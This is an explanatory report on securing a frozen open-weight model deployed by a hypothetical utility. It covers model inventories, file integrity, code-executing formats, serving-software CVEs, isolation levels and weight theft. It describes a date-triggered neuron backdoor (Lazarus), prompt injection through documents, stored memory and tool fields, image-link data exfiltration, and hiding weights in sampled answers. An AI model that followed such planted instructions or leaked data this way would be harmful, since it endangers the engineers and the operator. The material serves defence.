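A model can pass a safety test because it could not do something harmful or because it refused to. A better harness may later let it plan a long task that it couldn't plan during testing, and a new jailbreak may get it to comply with harmful requests that it refused. If the test report doesn't separate the two kinds of pass, the operator has little idea which of these developments to watch for.

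Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. This is sensible, but it is hard to know how large the buffer should be. Astra's score at the "low" setting was 80 points higher with one harness than with the other, and no reasonable margin would cover a gap that large. A developer that tests a model with its own best harness will leave a smaller gap than an outside group with a generic one, but either result is better read as a minimum for what the weights can do.

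The utility's own changes are likely to matter most. If the utility later lets the assistant open work orders or retry failed tasks, the old test results will no longer cover the system.

### Models that are too weak to do much harm

An old model may also not be capable enough to be dangerous. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes resisted attacks better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions, and lost track of the task or produced nonsense. This could also explain part of the Cisco results. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety for Gemma's low score in conversations, but Gemma was a very small model, with about one billion parameters, and may not have been capable enough to give the attackers what they wanted. The study can't separate the two explanations because it didn't compare different sizes of the same model.

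Weak models also benefit less from elicitation. Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques work only once a model is large enough, and that chain of thought usually helps larger models more. This somewhat limits how much a better harness can improve an old model.

Someone who wants general help with a crime has little reason to struggle with a 2024 model when stronger open-weight models are available. For this kind of misuse, the additional risk from the old model probably falls over time, even as people find more ways to jailbreak it.

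This is less reassuring for the utility, because its assistant is a target mainly for what it has access to and who relies on it. An attacker can't get the company's documents from a stronger model elsewhere, and the engineers don't take switching advice from one. The attack can also work on a fairly weak language model, because the assistant only has to follow one planted sentence to leave the lockout step out of an answer.

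## Recording what is deployed and checking that the copy is intact

If someone publishes an attack on a 2024 model, the utility first has to work out whether it runs that model. "The 70-billion-parameter one" could mean several snapshots, and an attack may depend on the serving software or the harness as well as the weights. The engineer who set up the assistant probably knows which versions it uses, but may not work there in five years. The utility also needs to know that the files on its servers are still the ones it tested.

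### The inventory record

An operator's record should list everything that can change the model's answers, who is responsible for the system, and how long each part will receive fixes. The things that can change the answers include the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness puts before every question) and any adapters. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the serving software combines with the main weights, usually to specialise a model for one kind of work. It can change the answers considerably while the main file keeps the same hash.

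The utility's record might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | 70-billion-parameter chat model, 2024 release, commit 4be19d7 |
| Source | The developer's own account on Hugging Face, downloaded 14 October 2024 |
| Hashes | SHA-256 hashes of 30 weights files, the tokenizer, the chat template and the configuration files |
| File format | Safetensors |
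| Serving software | Name, version 5.3, last patched 8 September 2026; graphics driver version |
| Sampling settings | Always pick the most likely piece of text; answers up to 600 words |
| System prompt | Version 7, approved March 2026, with its own hash |
| Adapters | None |
| Connected data | Maintenance document store; the documents team and two contractors can add files |
| Tools | Document search only |
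| Owner | Head of maintenance engineering, with a named deputy |
| Last test | 2 June 2026, 400 questions, results stored with this record |
| Support dates | Weights: none published. Serving software: security fixes until March 2027 |

The small files need hashes too. The tokenizer splits text into the pieces the model reads, and the chat template marks where the system prompt ends and the engineer's question begins. Someone who can edit the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. Writing "none" under adapters when there are none also helps, because a blank could mean nobody checked.

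Customers who use a provider's pinned version can fill in fewer fields. They can record the snapshot's name, their own prompt and harness, and any withdrawal date the provider has announced, but they have no model file to hash.

A table works for one model, but a company with two hundred would want a format that its tools can search. For ordinary software, that format is a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how contributors developed an AI bill of materials by extending SPDX, an international standard for such lists, to cover AI systems. With one for each system, the utility could take a few seconds to find every assistant that uses a particular library or snapshot. This would help more with libraries than with weights, because reports of flaws in models often don't name a snapshot.

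### Support dates for weights

The last row of the record is the hardest to fill in. Software suppliers announce the end of support in many different ways, and some don't announce it at all. OpenEoX is a proposed common format for these announcements that computers can read. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, an article published by the security organisation OWASP, set out its four milestones, which fit the utility's model rather awkwardly:

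| Milestone | Meaning | The utility's 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| General availability | The first release of the product | The day the developer published the weights |
| End of sales | The last day to buy it through the vendor's channels | Nobody sells it; the closest event would be the developer removing the download |
| End of security support | Security patches stop | No date, because the developer never promised any patches |
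| End of life | All support and maintenance stop | No date |

Harband and Roguski, who each help to run one of the two projects, also explain how OpenEoX fits with a second format, the Common Lifecycle Enumeration (CLE). OpenEoX is meant for large vendors with complicated policies, such as paid extended support or different dates in different regions. CLE is simpler, and a single volunteer could use it to announce that version 1.2.3 has reached its end of life or that a project has a new name. Ecma International, which publishes the CLE standard, designed it to work with software bills of materials. Documents in the two formats can link to each other, so a CLE end-of-life notice could link to an OpenEoX document explaining how to migrate.

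OpenEoX does not formally cover AI models, although members of its committee have said that it could. The committee's charter from the standards body OASIS Open limits its work to "commercial and open source software and hardware". In April 2025, Santos sent the committee a draft white paper (*OpenEoX White Paper in New Template*) whose abstract included the sentence "OpenEoX can also apply to AI models". Another member suggested slightly firmer wording.

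The press release for the finished paper, OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025), again describes the scope as software and hardware. It quotes a Microsoft executive who thinks standard support dates are especially important for AI systems, but those systems contain much ordinary software, so his remark doesn't mean that the scope includes weights. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Propose Standard For End-of-Life Security Disclosures* is roughly accurate in reporting an initial focus on software and hardware, with fields that could also work for models.

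The specification was still unfinished in April 2026, when Hagen (2026) asked the committee in *Motion for #176* to prepare version 1.0 of its core for submission as a draft. For now, the utility can expect useful dates for its serving software and operating system, but its entry for the weights will probably stay at "none published", which someone could easily misread as "still supported". The utility should add its own date for reviewing the model.

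### When a model's name changes hands

The record needs an exact source because a model's name can later refer to a different model. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open-weight models, identifies each model by its author's name followed by its own, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the same author name and upload a different model under the old name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that an attacker could use this to get into cloud systems.

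After a simple deletion, programs that request the model get an error, so someone will probably notice the problem before an attacker registers the name. The danger is greater when a company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to a new account and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old names to the new ones, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update their code. If an attacker later registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's files.

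Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, and both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them, though on Vertex AI this was a container with limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names anyone could register. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans for orphaned models daily and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

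This risk probably grows as a model ages, since companies merge, close and clean up old accounts. The utility's running copy is safe because the files are already on its servers. The danger would arise if a server failed and a new administrator rebuilt it with an old script that downloads the model by name. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that such scripts specify a commit, which identifies one exact version of the files. If someone has replaced the model, the download should fail instead of fetching the wrong one. They also recommend keeping a scanned copy in storage that the company controls, which suits a frozen model well because there are no updates to miss.

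### Hashes and signatures

To check its copy, the utility calculates a hash of every file and compares it with a reference list. A server that reads 500 megabytes per second can check all 140 gigabytes in under five minutes, so the utility can run the check every night and whenever the software loads the model. A match shows that a file is the same as the one that produced the reference hash, but not that the file is safe, because any flaw or backdoor in the original is also in the copy.

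How much a match proves also depends on where the reference hashes came from and where they are stored. The developer is the best source, and the ETSI standard requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release. If the utility had calculated its own reference hashes only in 2026, it could not use them to detect earlier changes. An intruder who replaced the weights could also replace the list of hashes if the utility kept both on the same server.

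A digital signature makes the list much harder to forge. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced a signing framework developed by an industry group with more than 40 partners. Organisations adopt it in stages, starting with signatures that let them detect unauthorised changes. A valid signature shows whose key was used to sign the list, but the signer may have missed a flaw in the files, or someone may have stolen the key.

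If the developer never signed the 2024 files, the utility can sign its own list when it approves the model. That signature would only show that the files haven't changed since approval, but this is most of what the utility needs to know from year to year. It should store the public key and the checking software with the archived files, because it may want to repeat the check long after the original tools are no longer available.

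### File formats that can run code

A file can match its hash, carry a valid signature, and still run an attacker's code when the serving software opens it. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is the best-known format that allows this. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, including one that gives an attacker remote access. Safetensors is a safer format that stores only arrays of numbers and their names and sizes. Hive Security notes that safetensors cannot execute code by design, and advises extra scrutiny for any model not available in that format.

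Models for the machine-learning library Keras can include Lambda layers, which contain arbitrary Python functions that run when the model is loaded. Keras had a protection against this, but it didn't cover older files. In *Hacking the AI*, Jarvis (2026) describes using a Lambda layer to break into a practice server that accepted uploaded models. He had remote access within seconds and full control within an hour.

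Keras has a setting, safe_mode, that should block these functions and is on by default. According to Jarvis, researchers at Oligo Security found that it worked only for the newer .keras files. When someone loaded an older .h5 file, Keras ignored the setting without warning, so an attacker only had to save the model in the old format. The original flaw is CVE-2024-3660, and the bypass is CVE-2025-9905, which Keras 3.11.3 fixes. This account comes from a practitioner's blog. It also reports that Google's security team told researchers it doesn't consider safe_mode a security boundary, which is a good reason for caution even after the upgrade.

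Operators of frozen models are especially likely to have this problem, because they have old files and may have frozen their libraries along with the weights. Jarvis describes users who found it very disruptive to upgrade from older versions of TensorFlow, which many Keras models run on. A company with an old pickle file can open it once on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or other secrets, save the weights in the safetensors format, and check that the model still gives the same answers. The converted file will have a different hash, so the record should include both hashes and the date of the conversion.

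The utility already uses safetensors, so loading the weights runs no hidden code. But models on Hugging Face can also come with separate code, which safetensors does not protect against. The utility should turn off any setting that lets the serving software run that code.

### Comparing answers after loading

Once the model is loaded, the utility can compare its answers with stored ones. When the engineers approve the model, they save its answers to, say, 50 fixed questions and the probabilities it gave to the most likely next pieces of text. After every restart or patch, a script asks the same questions again. Because the wording can vary from run to run, comparing the probabilities works better, as long as the comparison allows for their normal variation.

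A match shows that the system still behaves the same way on those 50 questions. The comparison can reveal problems that hashes of the weights miss, such as an unexpected adapter or a new setting that stores the weights less precisely to save memory. It is also the only one of these checks that a customer using a provider's pinned version can run.

Comparing answers can also catch some memory faults that the hashes miss. The hashes describe the files on disk, but the model runs from a copy in the memory of the graphics processors. If a bit in that copy flips from 0 to 1 or back, the file on disk stays the same and its hash still matches. Bits can flip by accident, or an attacker may be able to flip them with Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of memory so often that it disturbs the electrical charge in the rows next to them. The attacker generally has to run a program on the same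 hardware, so machines shared with strangers are more exposed than the utility's own servers.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, flipping the least significant bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it to about 0.0201, which nobody would notice. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, changes it to about 7 × 10³⁶. One weight that large can overwhelm later calculations and turn the answers into nonsense.

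The 50 questions would probably expose a fault that severe, but they could miss one that affects only a few topics. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits automatically, but administrators can disable it on some graphics cards, so the utility should make sure it is on. Reloading the model from verified files also restores the original weights.

### Backdoors that wait

None of these checks would find a backdoor that was already in the weights when the utility downloaded them. The hash would match every night, and the stored answers would match too unless one of the questions contained the trigger.

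An attacker could plant a behaviour that is triggered by a certain date or by the name of a future product. A language model has no clock, but the date often appears in the logs, document headers or system prompt it is given. Tests run before that date or the product's release would probably miss the behaviour, and the longer the model stays in service, the more new dates and names its input will contain.

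The utility could look for simple date triggers by adding future dates to its test questions. Covering ten years of dates in five formats takes about 18,000 prompts per question, which is practical for a handful of questions. But a trigger can be any phrase, so no list could cover them all.

Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model by altering fewer than ten neurons, the small units of calculation inside it. Their method, Lazarus, uses neurons that normally have almost no effect on the output. The attacker has to be able to change the weights before deployment, but doesn't need to retrain the whole model or control the harness. In the paper's opening example, an AI agent passes all the relevant evaluations, then sees the date 2027-01-01 and runs a command that gives an attacker control of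 the machine.

An attack counted as a success if the model produced the whole planted command in a test run that contained the trigger:

| Model | Neurons altered | Training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT. The paper's abstract calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's lower figures. Even 51 percent would be a serious problem in an agent that encounters the trigger many times.

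Ordinary tests showed little sign of the change. Neither model in the table produced the command in any test run without the trigger, and the altered Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a set of computer tasks. The researchers also measured how much the alteration changed the probabilities of the next piece of text on ordinary inputs. For Nemotron with the larger training set, the average divergence was 0.0022. By a standard inequality, the probability of any particular next piece therefore shifted by no more than about 3 percentage points on average.

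The harm from a planted command depends on what the agent has permission to do. The utility's assistant can only search documents, so a command would appear on an engineer's screen as odd text. A false statement such as "no lockout required" would be more dangerous, because it is short and an engineer might believe it. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security that is closer to this case. Mithril edited an open-weight model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

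If someone altered the utility's weights after the download, the nightly hash would reveal it, even if the change affected only a few neurons. Hashing wouldn't help if an employee of the developer made the change before publication, or if the utility had downloaded a version that a stranger had modified. Modified versions are common, because people compress models to run on smaller machines or train them further for particular jobs. The utility would be safer taking the official release and compressing it itself.

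### How well can anyone detect a backdoor?

Lazarus leaves unusual patterns in the neurons it alters. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that looks for these patterns and does not require a clean copy of the model. It flagged 91.4 percent of the altered models in the test, with a false-positive rate of 9.7 percent.

The detector is less useful for screening downloads than these rates suggest. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 models on a download site had this kind of backdoor. The detector would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 9,700 clean models, so less than 1 percent of the flagged models would have a backdoor. A pass would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The utility has only one model to check, so it would be worth running the detector and having a specialist examine any warning.

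The estimate applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to avoid leaving the same patterns. A backdoor can also get into a model through its training data, and may then be spread over many more weights. Zeng and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which backdoors added through further training survived later safety training, so a developer's safety work doesn't rule them out.

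Older detection methods often don't suit a downloaded language model. Some search for a small input pattern that forces a classifier to choose one category, but a language model's trigger can depend on context and its output can be a whole command. Others look for suspicious examples in the training data, which the utility doesn't have. Pruning seems better suited to Lazarus, because it removes neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs and then trains the model further. But it hasn't been shown to remove every planted command, and it would change the model's weights, so the utility would have to check the valve answers again.

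Someone who runs a modified model can compare it with the official release. Compression and further training usually change weights throughout the model, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few of them. This comparison could reveal a backdoor that a stranger added, but not one already in the official release. Zeng and colleagues advise users to treat any audit as evidence, not a guarantee, and to keep passwords, sensitive files and production systems out of the model's reach unless it needs them.

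## Isolating the model and limiting what it can reach

Network isolation limits who can connect to a model, and permissions restrict the systems and data it can use. An operator of frozen weights depends heavily on both, because it can't train away a weakness that an attacker has found. The serving software should be isolated too, because attackers can use its bugs to take over the server.

### Four levels of isolation

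| Level | Who can still attack | Work for the operator | How patches arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the internet | Anyone | Logins, limits on use, very quick patching | The server downloads them |
| Private network | Employees, contractors, and intruders already inside the network | Firewall rules and user accounts | The server downloads them |
| Private network with outbound traffic blocked, except to approved addresses | The same people, though they will struggle to get data out | A list of approved addresses and an internal store of software packages | Staff copy them to the internal store, and the server fetches them from there |
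| Air gap | Insiders, people who can enter the building, and anyone who can tamper with what staff carry in | Staff have to check, carry and install every file | On physical media or through a one-way link |

A private network shuts out strangers who scan the internet for open servers, but an attacker who infects one laptop inside it can send the model anything the laptop's owner could. The server can also still make outbound connections, so someone who takes it over can download more tools and send the company's documents to any address.

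Blocking outbound traffic removes most of those options if the list of approved addresses is short. Public hosting sites are a poor choice for the list because an intruder can open an account on one and upload stolen files. The block also doesn't cover the engineers' own computers. A planted instruction could make the assistant include an image link in its answer, with a passage from a confidential document hidden in the web address. When the engineer's browser loads the image, it sends that passage to the attacker, and the request doesn't pass through the server's firewall. The utility can prevent this by displaying answers as plain text.

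The block will irritate administrators at first because programs that check a licence or download a missing file at startup will stop working, often not until the next restart. A frozen model causes less of this trouble than most software because it has no updates to download.

In 2026, several test environments that AI developers believed were isolated turned out not to be. The utility should therefore test its block on outbound traffic by trying to send a harmless file out of the server, on a schedule and after every firewall change.

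### Servers that anyone can reach

Some operators open a model to the internet by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on the results, put China's share at a little over 30 percent.

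The total greatly overstates how many servers were open at any one time. The scans recorded 36 percent of the hosts only once. Another 13 percent, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76 percent of all observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the scans may also have counted some machines more than once. The 23,000 persistent hosts are a better measure of the problem, and they are the ones an attacker can rely on.

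About 48 percent of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run functions or contact other systems through the software around it. SentinelLABS considers this the most severe risk when the server also requires no login. The figure is based on the capabilities each server listed, so it doesn't show whether anyone had connected a useful tool.

An attacker who finds an open server can use it to write spam at the owner's expense. If the server also searches private documents, the attacker may not need a jailbreak. They can ask which passwords or API keys (secret codes that give a program access to a service) the documents contain, and a helpful model will look them up.

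The hosts also ran very similar models. Nearly half used the same compressed 4-bit format, and the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families were the most common. A single attack on a popular model could therefore work on thousands of machines. Warning their owners would be difficult, because the researchers couldn't classify the network type of 16 to 19 percent of hosts, depending on the method.

A private server can get its software from a source that anyone can access. Many companies package a program with everything it needs, sometimes including a model, in a file called a container image, and store these images in a container registry. For *Silent Sabotage*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public internet and found 8,817 registries that were supposed to be private but required no login. About 71 percent of them (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads.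 Oliveira and Fiser found 1,453 different AI models in the images they examined.

Oliveira and Fiser inferred the upload permissions from how the registries responded to web requests, without uploading anything. Their estimate is plausible because another researcher they cite uploaded harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or about 81 percent. The scan can't show how many of the registries supplied systems in active use.

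Oliveira and Fiser also demonstrated the attack this makes possible in a mock environment. They downloaded an image, altered the model inside it, and uploaded the altered image to the registry for the next server to fetch. If the model is frozen, that image might stay in the registry for a year before it is used, because nobody deploys anything until a server fails. The utility's hash check would catch the change, provided the reference list is stored elsewhere.

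### Flaws in the serving software

vLLM is one of the most widely used serving programs, and its recent record shows how quickly an old version accumulates known flaws. The most serious recent example is CVE-2026-22778, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) listed on 2 February. It has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and combines two bugs.

An attacker first sends vLLM an invalid image, and the error message reveals a memory address. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable positions in memory to make attacks harder, but according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778*, the leaked address reduces the possible positions from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker then sends a link to a malicious video, which exploits a bug in the decoder and lets them run any command on the server. A default vLLM installation requires no login, and GitLab warns that the attack can work even with an API key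 enabled.

Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. For operators who can't upgrade, OX Security suggests disabling the video feature. The utility's model accepts only text, so it isn't vulnerable to this attack. Disabling every feature a model doesn't use is an easy defence, and it suits a frozen model because nobody will need those features later.

A company may also run vLLM without knowing it, as part of another product. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-22778* lists two Red Hat AI products as affected. Red Hat was still revising its part of the entry on 29 June, almost five months after the first advisory.

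OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes another flaw, in how vLLM unpacks data from users. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* reports that two files in vLLM did not apply the setting that forbids a model from bringing its own code, so an operator who had switched that off could still run it. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523*, which appeared on 22 June 2026, concerns a security check that a malicious model could bypass.

| Flaw | vLLM versions affected | Fixed in | What the attacker needs |
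|---|---|---|---|
| PYSEC-2026-2018 | 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 | Access to the server's API |
| CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 until the fix | 0.14.1 | A way to send a video link to a video model |
| CVE-2026-27893 | 0.10.1 until the fix | 0.18.0 | An operator who loads a malicious model |
| CVE-2026-41523 | All until the fix | 0.22.0 | An operator who loads a malicious model |

A company that had stayed on version 0.11.0 would have all four flaws, while one that had stayed on 0.8.2 would have only the last, because the other three entered the code later. The older version has other problems, though, so this isn't a good reason to run it. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes a flaw with a severity of 8.0 in the V0 engine, an older component that vLLM switched off by default in version 0.8.0. The flaw affects only models split across several machines in a particular way, and the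 utility could avoid it by running its model on a single server with several graphics cards.

Freezing the model helps because two of the flaws in the table require someone to load a malicious model, and the utility loads the same verified files every time. The utility can also configure its firewall so that only the harness can connect to the serving software and ordinary users have no direct access to the API. These measures would make all four flaws hard to exploit even on an unpatched server, but the next flaw may not be as easy to avoid.

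Old flaws stay useful to attackers for years. The SamSam ransomware attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012 (RAND, 2024). In its report on protecting model weights, RAND, a US research organisation, recommends that organisations facing serious criminals install critical updates on production systems within seven days.

An old model can make that deadline hard to meet. The next version of the serving software may drop support for the model's design or its compressed format. It may also require a newer graphics driver that doesn't work with the cards the company bought in 2020, in which case installing a free security patch could cost as much as a new server. Even if everything works, the engineers have to check the assistant's answers again before they rely on it, and someone is likely to suggest postponing the update until after the busy season.

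An operator can usually run the same weights in more than one program. If vLLM dropped support for the utility's model, the company could try SGLang, Triton or Ollama, perhaps after converting the file. If no current program can run the model, the company can put a small, fully patched gateway in front of the old serving software. The gateway would check each user's login and pass on only plain text of limited length. This greatly reduces what an attacker can send but leaves the old flaws in place, so the company should review the model sooner than planned.

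### Getting patches across an air gap

Patches take longest to reach an air-gapped system. Precision Federal, a company that designs such systems for classified networks, says operators choose a model and its software once, keep them for months, and update them through a deliberate transfer process. Someone has to download the patch on a connected machine, check its signature, scan it for malware, carry it to the air-gapped system and try it on a test copy before installing it. Someone also has to carry in the vulnerability scanner's list of known flaws, and if that list is out of date, the server can appear fully patched when it isn't.

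A data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, can replace some of the carrying of files by hand. OPSWAT sells one product that sends logs and operating data out of a protected network with no path back, and another that scans software packages and other files before passing them across. An inward diode delivers patches and lets nothing out, but it will also deliver any malicious file the scanner misses. Attackers can't send commands in through an outward diode, though a stolen document can still leave through it.

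Some designs freeze the serving software as well as the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect models from attacks by the most advanced states. They would use data diodes, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but considers them unsuitable for general use because of their fixed software and limited connectivity. The slides of *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describe a similar trade-off, with no networking, restricted physical inputs, and intermittent service.

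These facilities would have very few features to attack, and their builders would have formally verified the most important parts. That makes it safer to leave their software unchanged, though doing so seems to conflict with RAND's own advice to install critical updates within a week. A company that puts an ordinary server behind an air gap and then stops patching it would be running old software without that verification.

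Air gaps can also be breached. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among 38 ways to steal weights, and mentions Iran's nuclear programme as one of several well-protected organisations that have suffered severe breaches. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft published in July 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, compares large AI facilities with scientific supercomputers and gives basic security recommendations. It will be of limited help to a company with only one server.

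### Theft of the weights

For a developer that keeps a model's weights secret, the main purpose of isolation is to prevent their theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, so a thief can remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 is meant to stop even their highest-priority operations. In 2024, RAND thought level 5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for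 level 5 that AI developers could meet by 2028 or 2029.

RAND's higher security levels limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At level 3, one option lets researchers run any code on the weights, as long as the total output stays below about 1 percent of the weights' size per year. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. At level 4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable limits all outgoing connections combined to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the software.

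RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. This would shrink the utility's 140-gigabyte file to 35 gigabytes. RAND also suggests planning for an effective size of no more than a tenth of the original, to allow for better compression in future.

| Outbound limit | Full file, 140 GB | 4-bit copy, 35 GB | One tenth of the file, 14 GB |
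|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 39 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 162 days | 41 days | 16 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 40 years | 10 years | 4 years |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second would let someone steal the 4-bit copy overnight. At 10 kilobytes per second, the theft would take weeks, giving a security team a reasonable chance of noticing. A 600-word answer is about 4 kilobytes, so the assistant could still send two answers every second. Logs and backups would exceed the limit, so they would have to stay inside the protected area or leave by another controlled route.

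The limit has to apply to all connections together. If the utility allowed 10 kilobytes per second on each of 100 connections, an attacker who used them all could again copy the full file in 39 hours. Small models are also hard to protect this way. A model with one billion parameters takes up about 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so an attacker could copy it in 14 hours at 10 kilobytes per second. Thiergart and colleagues, who rely on a hardware limit as the last line of defence, say it works only if the weights are much larger than the output the system needs to send.

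An attacker who controls the server could also hide the model's weights in ordinary answers. When a model picks each piece of text at random, the attacker can replace some of the random choices with ones that encode the weights, and the answer still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence in which a separate trusted server repeats the calculation with the same random numbers and checks whether the model would have chosen each piece, allowing for small rounding differences.

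This cut the amount of hidden data the attacker could send by more than 99.5 percent on a 30-billion-parameter model. Stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. The tests covered only open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters, so the 200-day figure is an extrapolation.

Rinberg and colleagues note that a stolen model may be worth little by the time a very slow theft is complete. This is less reassuring for frozen weights, because pieces stolen months apart still belong to the same model. If the developer retrained the model every few months, the thief might have to start again. A frozen model does lose value as newer ones overtake it, but a thief who wants it for one particular customer's system may not care.

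RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work. The disagreement probably depends largely on who would be using the model. A strict limit would hardly affect an assistant that sends short answers, but it would hinder researchers who study a model's internal calculations, because they need to move a great deal of data.

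The utility doesn't need any of this for its weights. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, since a thief can download it. The utility still has to prevent anyone from altering its copy, and it may have other secrets on the same server. If it trained an adapter on its fault reports, the adapter might be a 400-megabyte file that reveals something about them. At 10 kilobytes per second, someone could copy that file out in 11 hours and a 2-megabyte manual in under four minutes. No practical limit on speed would be low enough to protect the utility's documents, so it has to control where data can go.

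### A level for the utility

The utility should run the assistant on a private network with outbound traffic blocked. The server needs to reach only the document store, the internal store of software packages and a machine that collects logs, so the list of approved addresses doesn't need to include any outside the company. A separate machine downloads patches, and staff check them before adding them to the internal store. With some practice, the company could meet RAND's seven-day target this way.

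*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped systems for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, which the utility runs. The recommendation is meant to keep operators in control of sensitive data that they might otherwise send to models in the cloud. The utility already gets much of this benefit by running the model on its own servers.

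An air gap would also make the assistant more dangerous in one respect. Engineers need the latest revision of each procedure, and someone would have to carry every revision across by hand. If a new switching procedure took three days to reach the assistant, it would meanwhile give engineers the old one as if it were current. For this company, that seems more likely to cause an accident than a spy getting through a well-maintained firewall.

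The choice depends on the assistant having no connection to the systems that operate switches and valves. Those systems belong on a separate network that the assistant's server can't reach. If engineers want the assistant inside an air-gapped substation, the company can install a second copy there with its own documents and display the date of the last update above every answer.

### Instructions that arrive in documents

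No level of isolation stops prompt injection. A firewall filters traffic by source and destination, so it lets through a maintenance document that an approved contractor sends by an approved route, even if the document contains malicious instructions. At an air-gapped site, an employee carries the same document in on a drive, and the malware scan misses the instructions because they are written in ordinary English.

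Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this even in a design meant to resist the most capable states. They require operators to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has passed an automated check and a human review. They say the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that reliable detection is still an open research problem. Human review could work for the utility if it receives 20 documents a week, but not if it receives ten thousand. Even with 20, a reviewer can miss white text on a white page or a sentence inside a diagram.

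Stored memory can make an injection last. Some harnesses save notes from one conversation, such as which substation an engineer looks after, and add them to later ones. If a planted line makes the model save the note "lockout is optional on this site", the note will keep affecting answers after the original document is deleted. The nightly hash check won't detect this, because the weights haven't changed. An operator who uses memory should record where each note came from, keep each user's notes separate, and be able to delete them all. The utility's harness has no memory, and the company would be wise to keep it that way.

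Tool results carry the same risk. When a harness runs a search or queries a database, it adds the result to the model's input as text. An attacker who can write in any field that the tool reads, such as the comments box on a fault report, can use it to give the model instructions. Even a database that the operator trusts carries this risk if the public can fill in the form that feeds it.

### Limiting the damage

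Some planted instructions will get through, so the operator should set limits in advance on what the model can do if it follows one. The harness needs to enforce these limits in ordinary code, because a system prompt telling the model not to delete files is only more text, which a planted instruction may override.

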